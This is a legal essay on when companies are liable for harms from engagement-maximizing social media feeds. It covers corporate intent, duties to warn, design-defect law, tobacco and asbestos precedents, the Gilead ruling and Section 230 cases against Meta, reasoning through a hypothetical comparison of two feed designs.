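The consumer regulator sued under a statute that forbids unconscionable business conduct and expressly covers a "system of conduct". The college replied that it had never intended the risks to come about, but it lost in every court. In the High Court of Australia, Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems" and inferred the college's intention from its removal of checks that it knew were working. She listed evidence that can reveal such a system, including audit results, pay criteria and "default settings on automated programs". A feed's weights and the metrics used to set its engineers' bonuses would fit easily on that list.

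Justice Edelman held that a company can have an intention that no individual in it has, if senior people authorised the system, and that this can include the actions of automated processes. But he defined intention strictly, as a choice of ends or means. Foreseeing a result, even an inevitable one, is only evidence of having chosen it. Someone who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. Similarly, enrolling unsuitable students was how the college made its money, even though it did not want them for their own sake.

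The theory still has limited authority. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot decided the college's appeal on the trial judge's findings of fact. Bant herself calls the court's endorsement partial, though she thinks two other judges arguably accepted Gordon's analysis.

The case also leaves a gap for optimizers, because a feed can work well without anyone at the company knowing that it causes compulsive use. Bant's presumption therefore covers the objective but not necessarily the harm. In this case, the regulator had ordinary proof that the college knew of the harm. The college had recorded more than 200 complaints, and an audit had found that about 85% of the students charged by a partner without the safeguards never logged in. Three weeks before the change, a manager had urged the chief executive in writing to keep the checks.

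Whether the hypothetical company's harm is a means or a by-product, in Edelman's terms, may depend on which teenagers spend the extra time in the app. Compared with B, A adds an average of two minutes a day per teenager, and three more in every hundred lose control. If those three account for the whole gain, each spends about 67 extra minutes a day (2 ÷ 0.03), and their loss of control is arguably how the company gets the extra time. If the gain is spread evenly across all teenagers, the harm looks like a by-product. The company could check roughly by capping each person's counted time at, say, two hours a day and seeing whether A still beats B. If A's lead disappears, it came from the heaviest users.

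### The British senior-manager test

British criminal law attributes a guilty state of mind to a company through an individual with enough authority. Traditionally, prosecutors had to show that this individual was the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant one of a handful of people at the top. Since the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group, a company is also guilty of fraud or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending this rule to all criminal offences.

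The vice-president in charge of the feed would probably qualify, but the researcher and the engineer would not. If only those two saw the survey, the company would not be liable under this test, however long A had been running. An American court applying *respondeat superior* could base the company's liability on any employee's guilt, and Edelman's approach does not require a guilty individual. The British test also requires a crime, and shipping a feed that encourages compulsive use is not obviously one.

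### Judging the conduct alone

Ayres and Balkin regard AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. They would therefore mostly avoid looking for a state of mind and instead require the people and companies that use the programs to take reasonable care in design, training and supervision. Where a legal rule cannot work without intent, they would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They argue that the law examines a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty, because people who could be punished for honest errors may decide not to speak, a concern that does not apply to programs. They also argue that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a human with software.

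On this view, the survey matters because it makes the harm foreseeable, and managers don't help the company by leaving it unread. But Ayres and Balkin would apply a reasonableness standard even where the law requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, which invites the main complaint against collective knowledge, that it punishes carelessness as if it were knowledge. Their argument about liberty is also stronger for the program than for the people who set its objective, because the threat of liability can deter those people.

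California has adopted a narrower rule. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hypothetical company could not defend against a negligence claim by arguing that its feed learned on its own to keep teenagers online. It could still dispute causation and foreseeability. The statute creates no presumption about what a company knew, so a plaintiff whose claim requires knowledge must still prove it.

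### Software as part of the corporate mind

Diamantis, by contrast, argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law could treat a program's outputs as a company's thoughts if the company uses them as an employee would use their own memory. He extends to companies the idea that people do some of their thinking with recipes, maps and notes.

How much this adds depends on what the software contains. Suppose the company has a model that estimates each teenager's risk of losing control and stores the result in a database. If no employee has looked at it, the company doesn't know the risk under ordinary imputation, but on Diamantis's view it could. The feed in the example predicts only minutes. Its internal numbers may well contain patterns that go with compulsive use, but nobody has labelled them, and finding them would be a research project. Under the effort test Diamantis proposed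 in 2019, a court should be much readier to say that the company knew what was in the database than that it knew about the patterns in the feed.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also allow for artificial intent, but only for particular legal purposes. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person, and apply them to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. A court has less such behaviour to interpret in a feed that simply ranks posts by predicted minutes of use.

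### When the company keeps the system running

Critics of these theories can object that a system's effect does not prove that anyone chose it. Among its many effects, a feed may make one teenager less lonely and deprive another of an hour's sleep, and few people would say the company intended both merely because its software produced them. Connor Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, quotes the economist Dan Davies, who says that attributing motives to a company means making assumptions about "the inner workings of the black box". Elliott would ask whether the company's controls could take in and act on the information that the law required it to use. For a feed, that would mean asking whether a finding of harm could influence the launch decision.

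The objection is strong at launch, when the company may not know what a learned system will do. It is weaker once the company has a finding of harm, because someone can then decide whether to keep the system. The Singapore Court of Appeal took later knowledge into account for this reason, and the example of the cook's weekly pancakes illustrates the same point. The college stopped enrolling students in December 2015 but kept claiming fees for existing students until September 2016, and the Australian courts treated those further months as part of the unconscionable conduct.

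Keeping a system is good evidence of a choice only if someone with the power to change it received the finding and had time to act. If the hypothetical company gets its survey in March and replaces A with B in May, the quick correction suggests that the harm was a mistake. If it still runs A two years later, even though the vice-president has the survey and B is ready to ship, it has accepted the harm. That is enough to establish knowledge, or recklessness if the vice-president had real doubts about the survey. It does not establish purpose unless the company was also relying on the teenagers who lost control to provide its extra minutes.

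## When does a company's own research oblige it to warn users?

If a company keeps running design A after its survey and tells its teenage users nothing about the risk, that silence can be the basis for a failure-to-warn claim. The plaintiff must show that the company did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about, but does not have to show that it wanted anyone to be harmed.

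The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 legal summary that many American courts consult, has two rules on warnings. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. Section 10 covers warnings after the sale. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) notes that sellers must also warn other people who can reduce the risk, which would include parents for a feed used by 14-year-olds.

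California lets a plaintiff sue for negligence, strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness), or both. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instructions *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) and *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) list the elements of each claim.

| Element | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The company knew or should have known that the product was dangerous or likely to be | The risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science |
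| Significance | Part of the element above | The risk was a substantial danger in foreseeable use |
| Users' awareness | The company knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger | Ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk |
| Warning | The company did not warn adequately | The same |
| Conduct | A reasonable company would have warned | Does not matter |
| Causation | The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm | The same |

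Negligence and strict liability differ when a company had a sensible reason for not warning users. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted those of other scientists. That manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability for negligence. It would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger, because users are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Justice Mosk, dissenting in part, thought the distinction often made little practical difference, since both claims depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known.

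Both instructions apply to a "product", a word that describes a drug more easily than a social media feed. A failure-to-warn claim still went to the jury in K.G.M., the 2026 Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube.

### An expert's knowledge and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969, mostly in Texas. At the end of a workday he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. In January 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and a year later they removed his right lung because of a cancer called mesothelioma. He died before the trial. None of the manufacturers he sued had warned insulation workers or tested how its products affected them. The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger before about 1968.

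The jury found for Borel's widow and put the damages at about $79,000. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Judge Wisdom wrote that the law holds a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert keeps up with the literature. One of the manufacturers' own witnesses agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. Wisdom added that a manufacturer must test its product, must do research in proportion to the danger, and may not rely on others to warn of it. The manufacturers' lack of research therefore did not excuse them.

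This is compatible with the California appeal court's view that a failure to test cannot by itself cause an injury, because the plaintiff recovers for the missing warning rather than for the failure to test.

Asbestos makers could have learned most of what they needed to know from published medical research. There may be no published research on design A, because outside scientists usually cannot assign a platform's users to two versions of its feed. If the company has never run the survey either, a plaintiff has to argue that a careful company would have run it, and then show what the survey would have found. The plaintiff can skip both steps once the survey exists.

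### How serious, and how obvious?

Whether a company must warn users depends on the kind of harm as well as its likelihood. In a 1968 case that both *Borel* and *Anderson* quote, a drug company had sold a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The company thought this too rare to mention. A federal appeals court disagreed, because a risk of death or major disability calls for a "true choice" by the person who faces it.

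The difference between designs A and B is three teenagers in a hundred, which is 30,000 times the rate of the vaccine injury. But losing control over an app is much less serious than polio. The company's survey would be better evidence of a substantial danger if it had also covered lost sleep, missed school or self-harm.

A company has no duty to warn of obvious dangers, so it could argue that every teenager knows a feed is hard to put down. The asbestos makers tried a similar argument. Borel had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed that it dissolved in the lungs. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat the danger as obvious, because he had never realised that the dust could cause serious illness. Similarly, a teenager may know that the app takes up an evening without knowing that 8 users in 100 report losing control, or that the company has another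 design with a lower figure. The company's own research can also settle whether the danger was obvious. If it asked users whether they could stop whenever they liked, and most of those who later lost control said yes, the results show that they did not see the danger.

### A warning nobody would have heeded

Causation is usually the hardest element to prove. According to the notes to the strict-liability instruction, a defendant is not liable if the injury would have occurred even with adequate warnings. Borel testified on this point before he died, saying, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it."

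Suppose the hypothetical company tests a warning on design A and finds that it lowers loss of control from 8% to 7%. The warning would help only one in eight of the teenagers who lose control without it. As with the choice between the two designs, the plaintiff would need individual evidence, such as a parent's credible testimony that the phone would have stayed out of the bedroom with a warning.

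In some states, once a plaintiff shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that he or she would have followed an adequate one. *Are My Warnings Enough?* (Jacobson, 2022) describes this "heeding presumption." The company could then use its test result to rebut the presumption, and a jury might find a one-in-eight success rate persuasive.

It is also difficult to determine what the warning should have said. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, later proposed that every plaintiff should have to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. That would be hard for a plaintiff who had only a general sense that feeds are bad for teenagers. A plaintiff who had the company's survey could write a warning that gave the 8% figure and explained what "losing control" meant.

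### The cigarette makers' research

The fullest judicial account of companies whose research contradicted their public statements comes from the US government's case against the tobacco industry. The government sued for civil fraud under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, so it had to prove an intent to deceive, which a failure-to-warn claim does not require. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits and no jury, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

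The presidents of five cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan a response to public fears about smoking. In January 1954 the industry ran full-page newspaper advertisements stating that nobody had proved a link with lung cancer and that more research was needed. It maintained this "open question" position for more than forty years. Kessler found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964, when a report by the US Surgeon General marked a scientific consensus. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a colleague there who denied that smoking caused disease. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an implicit admission that the cigarettes already on sale were hazardous.

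For some time, tobacco companies knew more about "light" cigarettes than public health researchers did. Their studies showed that smokers made up for the lower nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar than the packet suggested. The companies kept marketing these brands to worried smokers as less harmful. On appeal, they compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone knows eating more cookies means eating more fat. The D.C. Circuit replied that smokers compensate largely without noticing.

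Kessler also found that the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to sustain addiction. But she ruled that the government had not proved they deliberately withheld feasible, less hazardous designs. The companies lost because of what they had said and concealed, so the case is weak authority for requiring a company to change its product in response to its research.

To find the companies liable for civil fraud, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Judge Kessler relied partly on the companies' collective knowledge, which the companies argued was a legal error in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*. The D.C. Circuit doubted the collective-knowledge theory but upheld the judgment on her other ground. Like the Fifth Circuit in *Southland*, it looked at what the individuals behind each statement knew. Sometimes there was direct proof of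 this. In 1971, Philip Morris president Joseph Cullman denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his own head of research had given him information to the contrary two years earlier.

In most instances the court inferred what the speaker knew. Under its reasoning, a judge or jury may infer an intent to defraud when company research consistently reached one conclusion, internal memos accepted it, and a senior executive publicly denied it, even if the memos never reached that executive. The research was central to the companies' planning, product development and advertising, and Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that their leaders knew nothing of it. The appeals court added that, at the very least, they had shown reckless disregard for the truth.

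A single survey in one team's folder would not support that inference, but several years of consistent studies that product teams used in their planning might.

The question for the D.C. Circuit was what the companies themselves had known, so it considered their additional argument about scientific uncertainty irrelevant. There was no consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986, and some scientists still had doubts after that. But in 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on lung damage in nonsmokers and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging". The industry's trade association told the public that another study contained a statistical error, although industry consultants said the association knew there was no such error.

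The meaning of "addiction" had changed over the years, but this did not help the tobacco companies, because Judge Kessler found that they had kept using an older, narrower definition as part of an effort to mislead people about how hard it is to quit smoking. Social media executives who accept "problematic use" but reject "addiction" face the same question about what they wanted listeners to believe, though an honest disagreement about a clinical term is not fraud.

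### After the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, makes a seller liable for not warning after the sale "if a reasonable person in the seller's position would provide such a warning". Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) summarises the conditions: the product poses a substantial risk, the seller can identify users who don't know about it, a warning can reach them, and the burden of giving it doesn't outweigh the risk. Many states recognise some version of the duty. In New Jersey, it covers dangers that the maker discovers or reasonably should discover, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*.

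Manufacturers fear the duty to warn users after a sale because a firm that sold a machine thirty years ago may not know who owns it now. Ross (2003) reports in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* that Henderson and Twerski called the duty "timeless" and a "monster duty".

A platform can easily warn its users. It knows which accounts use the feed and can message them all the same day at almost no cost. Losing viewing time when users read the warning and leave is a poor reason not to send it, because a warning is meant to let people make that choice. The company has a better argument if it runs hundreds of tests a year, because users will learn to swipe the messages away if it posts every unfavourable result.

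It is also unclear when a feed is "sold". A teenager who opened an account in 2022 receives a slightly different product every day. A court could treat each update as a new product under section 2(c), or treat the opening of the account as the sale and apply the post-sale duty to warn in section 10. In a state that recognises both duties, the choice matters little because the company has to act on what it knows now either way. In a state without a post-sale duty, the plaintiff would have to argue that each update is a new product.

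The company may also argue in its defence that its survey tested the March version and that engineers have retrained the ranking model many times since. This defence is weak if the objective still counts only minutes and nobody has repeated the survey, because the company then has little reason to think the harm has gone away. But if the company has switched to design B, it should remove any warning that quotes the 8% figure, which is out of date.

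### How certain must the finding be?

No court has set a percentage threshold for when a company must warn users. The notes to both California instructions quote a rule from drug cases that a maker need not warn of risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural". If the risk is more than that, a negligence claim requires only that the product was likely to be dangerous and that a reasonable company would have warned.

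In the first example, a company runs a preliminary survey of 200 teenagers who use design A, and 16 of them (8%) say they have lost control over their use. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. The survey included no users of other designs, so it cannot show that A causes the problem.

Then the company runs its controlled experiment on designs A and B, with 2,000 teenagers in each group. The three-point difference could plausibly be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 4.5, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Because the company assigned the designs at random, it can't explain the result by saying that teenagers with poor self-control prefer A.

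The better reading of *Borel* is that the preliminary survey obliges the company to run the experiment promptly. The company should warn users in the meantime if the suspected harm is grave. Waiting six months for better data is easier to defend when 16 teenagers report losing control than when 16 report a suicide attempt. One argument for always warning after the survey is that the expected harm is large and a message on the screen is easy to add. If researchers think there is a one-in-three chance that A causes the harm the experiment later measures, the expected number of extra cases among a million teenagers is 10,000. But the same reasoning would justify a warning about almost any suspicion, and the California Supreme Court pointed out in *Anderson* that makers could escape liability by using warnings too broad to be useful in practice.

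*Borel* also shows how an early study can give false reassurance. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to show. In 1965, researchers examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. The manufacturers relied on the 1945 survey in court, although it also recommended ventilation and breathing protection. A two-week launch test that finds no effect on well-being has the same weakness if compulsive use takes months to develop.

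After the controlled experiment, the company knows of the risk for the purposes of negligence. Strict liability is less settled, because that instruction refers to science that is "generally accepted", and nobody outside the company has seen the result. The Judicial Council of California (2011) reported that its proposed revision on which scientific knowledge should count drew more public comment than any other in that round. A company could argue that an unpublished experiment is not accepted science, which would let it avoid strict liability by keeping its findings secret. A court could reject that argument because the instruction covers risks that were "known" as well as those that were knowable, and *Anderson* protects makers only from liability for risks that were neither known nor knowable.

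## Is a warning enough, or must the company change the optimizer?

The hypothetical company's warning cut loss of control from 8% to 7%, whereas switching to design B would have cut it to 5%. A teenager who saw the warning, kept using the product and lost control can hardly claim that the company failed to warn them. But they may still have a claim for a design defect, meaning that the maker should have made the product itself safer.

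California has two tests for a defective design. Under one, jurors decide whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is hard to apply to a feed, since few people have any expectation about how many teenagers will lose control. Under the other, the risk-benefit test (also called risk-utility), jurors weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative, as Justice Groban explained for the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). In a strict liability claim, a plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury wins unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligent design claim, the plaintiff must show that the company balanced these factors unreasonably.

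The company's own experiment supplies evidence on most of these factors.

| Factor | Design A against design B |
|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | Teenagers report losing control, but the survey did not cover lost sleep or self-harm |
| Likelihood | 8% against 5% |
| Feasibility of the alternative | B exists, and 2,000 teenagers have used it |
| Cost | Two minutes of viewing out of 50, or 4% |
| Drawbacks for users | Not measured |

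Suppose the company earns ten cents in advertising for each hour that a teenager watches. Across a million teenagers, B would cost it about $1.2 million a year and spare 30,000 of them from losing control, or about $41 for each teenager spared. The company could hardly argue that B was impractical, though it could reply that teenagers enjoyed the extra minutes or that few of the 30,000 came to serious harm. If it ships A with the warning, 7% of teenagers lose control, compared with 5% under B, so B still spares 20,000.

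In a strict liability claim, it doesn't matter whether the vice-president opened the survey. The plaintiff can use its figures as evidence of how dangerous the product is without proving what anyone at the company knew.

### When the defect is the objective

If the company ships B and changes nothing else, its objective still counts only minutes. A new design C that holds teenagers for 51 minutes would beat B at the next launch review, even if 9% of them lost control. A state that wants to prevent future harm must account for C, so it has more reason than a plaintiff seeking damages for a past injury to argue that the objective itself is the defect.

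The safer alternative is then a different scoring rule, and the plaintiff has to show what that rule would have done. If a penalty or cap were too weak to make the optimizer choose B, the teenager would have suffered the same injury. The plaintiff's expert therefore has to specify the rule, not just testify that the company should have "given weight to well-being."

Nobody can work this out for a real feed from theory alone, and outsiders cannot run the long experiments that would show it. Plaintiffs will mostly have to rely on tests the company ran for its own purposes, including tests of safer versions that it rejected.

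A company that runs hundreds of tests a year will have hundreds of losing versions, and some are bound to look safer on some measure. Requiring the company to ship every safer-looking version would be absurd. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a 2026 case about HIV drugs.

### The drug that Gilead set aside

Gilead Sciences won approval in 2001 for an HIV drug based on a compound called TDF. HIV drugs of this family have saved millions of lives, but patients say TDF damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. Gilead was also working on a related compound, TAF, which seemed to fight the virus at a much lower dose. It compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 patients, 20 of whom took TAF. In 2004 it stopped developing TAF, saying the drug did not look different enough from TDF. It resumed work on TAF in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its TDF patent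 expired.

The patients allege that Gilead knew by 2004 that TAF was safer and held it back to make the most of both drugs' patents. Gilead denies knowing this and denies delaying TAF solely for profit.

About 24,000 patients brought negligence claims against Gilead, according to Word & Brown's *California's Highest Court Rules For Gilead In 'Duty To Innovate' Case* (2026). They argued that a company which has invented a drug it knows to be safer must take reasonable care in deciding when to sell it. They did not argue that TDF was defective, and they accepted that some doctors and patients prefer it. A California appeal court accepted their argument in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one on 3 August 2026.

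Groban doubted that a maker can ever be negligent over a product that is not defective, but assumed for the sake of argument that it can. He still found that drug companies owe no duty of care over whether and when to release a safer alternative. He reasoned that a company cannot reliably know a new drug is safer until it has finished large trials, and fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. Whether TAF would have spared a particular patient harm depended on those trials, the regulator's decision and a doctor's choice of prescription. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million. The court also feared that companies would stop testing backup drugs if early results could be used against them.

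Justice Evans, dissenting, would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew, since juries already handle equally technical evidence when a plaintiff claims that a drug is defective. She also pointed out that the majority's rule seems to protect a company even after the large trials are complete. That criticism is fair, because most of the majority's reasons concern drugs at an early stage of testing, but its conclusion is not limited to them.

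The hypothetical company would get little help from this ruling. It has already tested B on 2,000 teenagers, B can reach users without going through a regulator or doctor, and engineers could switch everyone to B in a day. Above all, the injured teenager would argue that A is defective, which is the argument the HIV patients gave up. Groban wrote that patients may still try to prove negligent design by pointing to a better alternative, and may sue for fraud or under consumer protection law.

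The ruling is more useful to a company whose safer version has only been sketched, or tested for two weeks on a few hundred users. If a jury finds A acceptably safe, a plaintiff will struggle to argue that the company should have finished a safer version sooner. The court left the question open for other industries, although it worried about suits against carmakers that had not yet fitted automatic braking. Chief Justice Guerrero, who agreed only with the result, would have settled the question for every manufacturer by requiring plaintiffs to prove a defect.

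### Who counts as a publisher?

Feed companies have a defence that drug companies lack, because Section 230 stops courts from treating a feed company as "the publisher or speaker" of other people's posts. Feed companies argue that deciding which posts to show, to whom and in what order is part of publishing, so a claim about ranking treats them as publishers even if the plaintiff calls it a design claim.

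Federal courts have read the word "publisher" in Section 230 in two ways, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court compared in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026). The Second Circuit read it broadly in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), where victims of Hamas attacks complained that Facebook's algorithm had brought Hamas's posts to interested users. The court held that such matching is part of publishing, so Section 230 barred the claim. The Fourth Circuit took a narrower reading from defamation law in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022). Under that reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would make the company liable both for passing material on and because of what the material says.

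Suppose a teenager complains that design A kept her awake until three in the morning, whatever the videos were about. Her claim could survive on the narrow reading, because she is not saying anything was wrong with the videos, but it could fail on the broad reading, because the company was choosing how to present them.

But some claims about ranking fail even under the narrow reading. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist in a Charleston church argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit ruled against her because, to show that the algorithm was dangerous, she had to show that it put one type of content ahead of another, which made Facebook's alleged fault depend on what other people had posted. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

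The Third Circuit had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Section 230 did not protect the recommendations because it covers only information from someone else, as Mass Law Blog explains. Under that reasoning, Section 230 would probably not have blocked the suit by the pastor's daughter either.

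*Anderson* helps plaintiffs get past Section 230 by treating ranking as the company's own speech, but the company can then invoke the First Amendment. The Third Circuit drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Supreme Court expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Design A, which counts only minutes, is close to that description. A company that had added penalties for content it considers harmful would have a better argument that its ranking expresses a judgment, so the more careful objective may have stronger constitutional protection.

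Rules that apply to feeds regardless of topic also seem to have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The Ninth Circuit rejected most of a trade group's challenge to a California law on addictive feeds for minors, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds*. But the court blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like and share counts from minors by default, because it found that rule was based on content.

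### The paint-drying objection

The Massachusetts decision of 10 April 2026 was the first by a state's highest court on whether Section 230 bars claims that a platform knowingly addicted young users, as CP24 reported in *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The state's attorney general objects to four groups of features on Instagram:

- about forty types of notification, switched on by default
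- an endless scroll, with videos that start by themselves
- posts and live videos that users must catch before they disappear
- rewards at unpredictable moments, including a delay that Meta allegedly built into the refresh gesture to heighten anticipation

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously let the case proceed. It reasoned that the state seeks to hold Meta liable for designing these features and misleading the public about safety, not for anything users posted. The ruling came before trial, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they did not consider Meta's other defences. In June 2026, Meta applied for more time to seek review by the US Supreme Court.

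Critics think the distinction between design and content is false. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody becomes addicted, and Masnick concludes that the features do harm only because of the content they deliver. The article quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory". Every search engine, forum and email filter arranges other people's material, so a rule that exposes Meta to design claims also exposes small services. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman wrote that the Massachusetts ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230's effect in that state.

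The paint-drying example shows that content is necessary for the harm. On the narrow reading of "publisher", however, Section 230 bars a claim only if the claim also depends on something being wrong with the content. The Massachusetts complaint compares Instagram's refresh gesture to a slot machine. People play slot machines for the payout, but a limit on how fast the reels may spin does not regulate the payout. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state, argues more broadly in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) that Meta claims more protection than the statute gives.

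This reply is convincing for autoplay but much less so for ranking. If A and B show the same posts in the same order, and differ only in whether the next video starts by itself, the choice of posts cannot explain why three more teenagers in a hundred lose control under A. If fewer lose control under B because it shows fewer dieting videos, the plaintiff is really complaining about dieting videos, and *M.P.* is a serious obstacle. A change to the objective falls between these cases, because an engineer can add a penalty for predicted loss of control without mentioning any topic, but the penalty works by showing teenagers different posts.

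The company could narrow the dispute by testing a third version that keeps A's posts in A's order but pauses every half-hour. If loss of control fell to 5%, the plaintiff would have a safer alternative without changing the selection of posts. If it stayed at 8%, the critics would have a much stronger case about this feed.

### The appeal that the Ninth Circuit would not hear

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, dismissed Meta's appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) on 10 August without deciding how far Section 230 protects ranking or any other feature. Meta had appealed against orders by Judge Gonzalez Rogers that let claims by states, school districts and local governments go forward in part. The court held that the statute gives companies a defence against liability but no right to avoid being sued, so Meta must wait for a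 final judgment before it can appeal.

The Massachusetts court had decided that procedural question the other way, relying on the statute's clause that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Meta therefore got an early appeal in Massachusetts, which it lost, but got none in the federal cases.

EFF, a digital rights group, warns that the Ninth Circuit's ruling will lead online services to take down users' posts at the first legal threat, or to stop hosting them altogether. A small forum may not be able to afford years of litigation, even if it would eventually win. Long litigation is also a risk for a company whose internal research has found harm, because plaintiffs use the period before trial to obtain that research.

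The Ninth Circuit may still narrow the defence. In a suit against Meta involving Myanmar law, another of its panels raised Section 230 on its own initiative and criticised how it applies. The post *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* calls this judicial activism.

### From the objective to what Meta said about it

For now, the trial judge limits the 29 states' unfairness claims to appearance filters, time-restriction tools and multiple accounts, which leaves out all four groups of features in the Massachusetts case. The states can argue that Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders did little good, but they cannot base an unfairness claim on the objective that keeps teenagers scrolling past them.

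Deception claims are different, because a company's own statements are not information provided by someone else. At a congressional hearing in 2021, a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, whether the business model was to keep "more eyeballs" engaged for longer. Davis replied, "Respectfully, Senator that is not actually how we build our products." To prove that statement about Meta's objective false, the states would have to show a jury what Meta had set its systems and teams to maximise, using much of the same evidence they would have used to attack the ranking directly.

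Before the first group of states went to trial, Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence that it had made false statements about how it moderates content, arguing that Section 230 protects moderation. The judge refused in July 2026, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). Even if Section 230 protects a decision to leave a post up, it does not protect false statements about how the company makes such decisions.

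Meta also asked the judge to exclude its internal studies of the platforms' risks. She replied that this would "effectively disembowel the case", since the studies bear on whether the company's statements were false and whether it knew they were. She left Meta free to object to individual studies that would prejudice the jury and prove little. She said she planned to remind jurors every day that Meta is not liable for what other people post.

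Meta's First Amendment arguments did not end the deception claims either. Meta argued that some of its statements were protected opinions, and that its testimony to Congress was protected as petitioning the government. In the June order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and left for trial the question of whether these statements were commercial. The court also cited evidence that Meta had repeated what it told officials to the public as part of its messaging campaigns.

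This route depends heavily on what a company has said. If Meta had never discussed how it builds its products, the states would have had a much weaker case, although they also accuse it of concealing what it knew. A jury that found Davis's answer deceptive would have decided that Meta misdescribed its objective, not that Meta had to change it.

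## What did social media companies' internal documents show?

Jurors can test Davis's answer about how Meta builds its products against many internal documents. Some became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave copies to Congress and the press. Many more became public in November 2025 through a court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In it, lawyers for six US school districts argue that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube harmed students and left schools with much of the cost.

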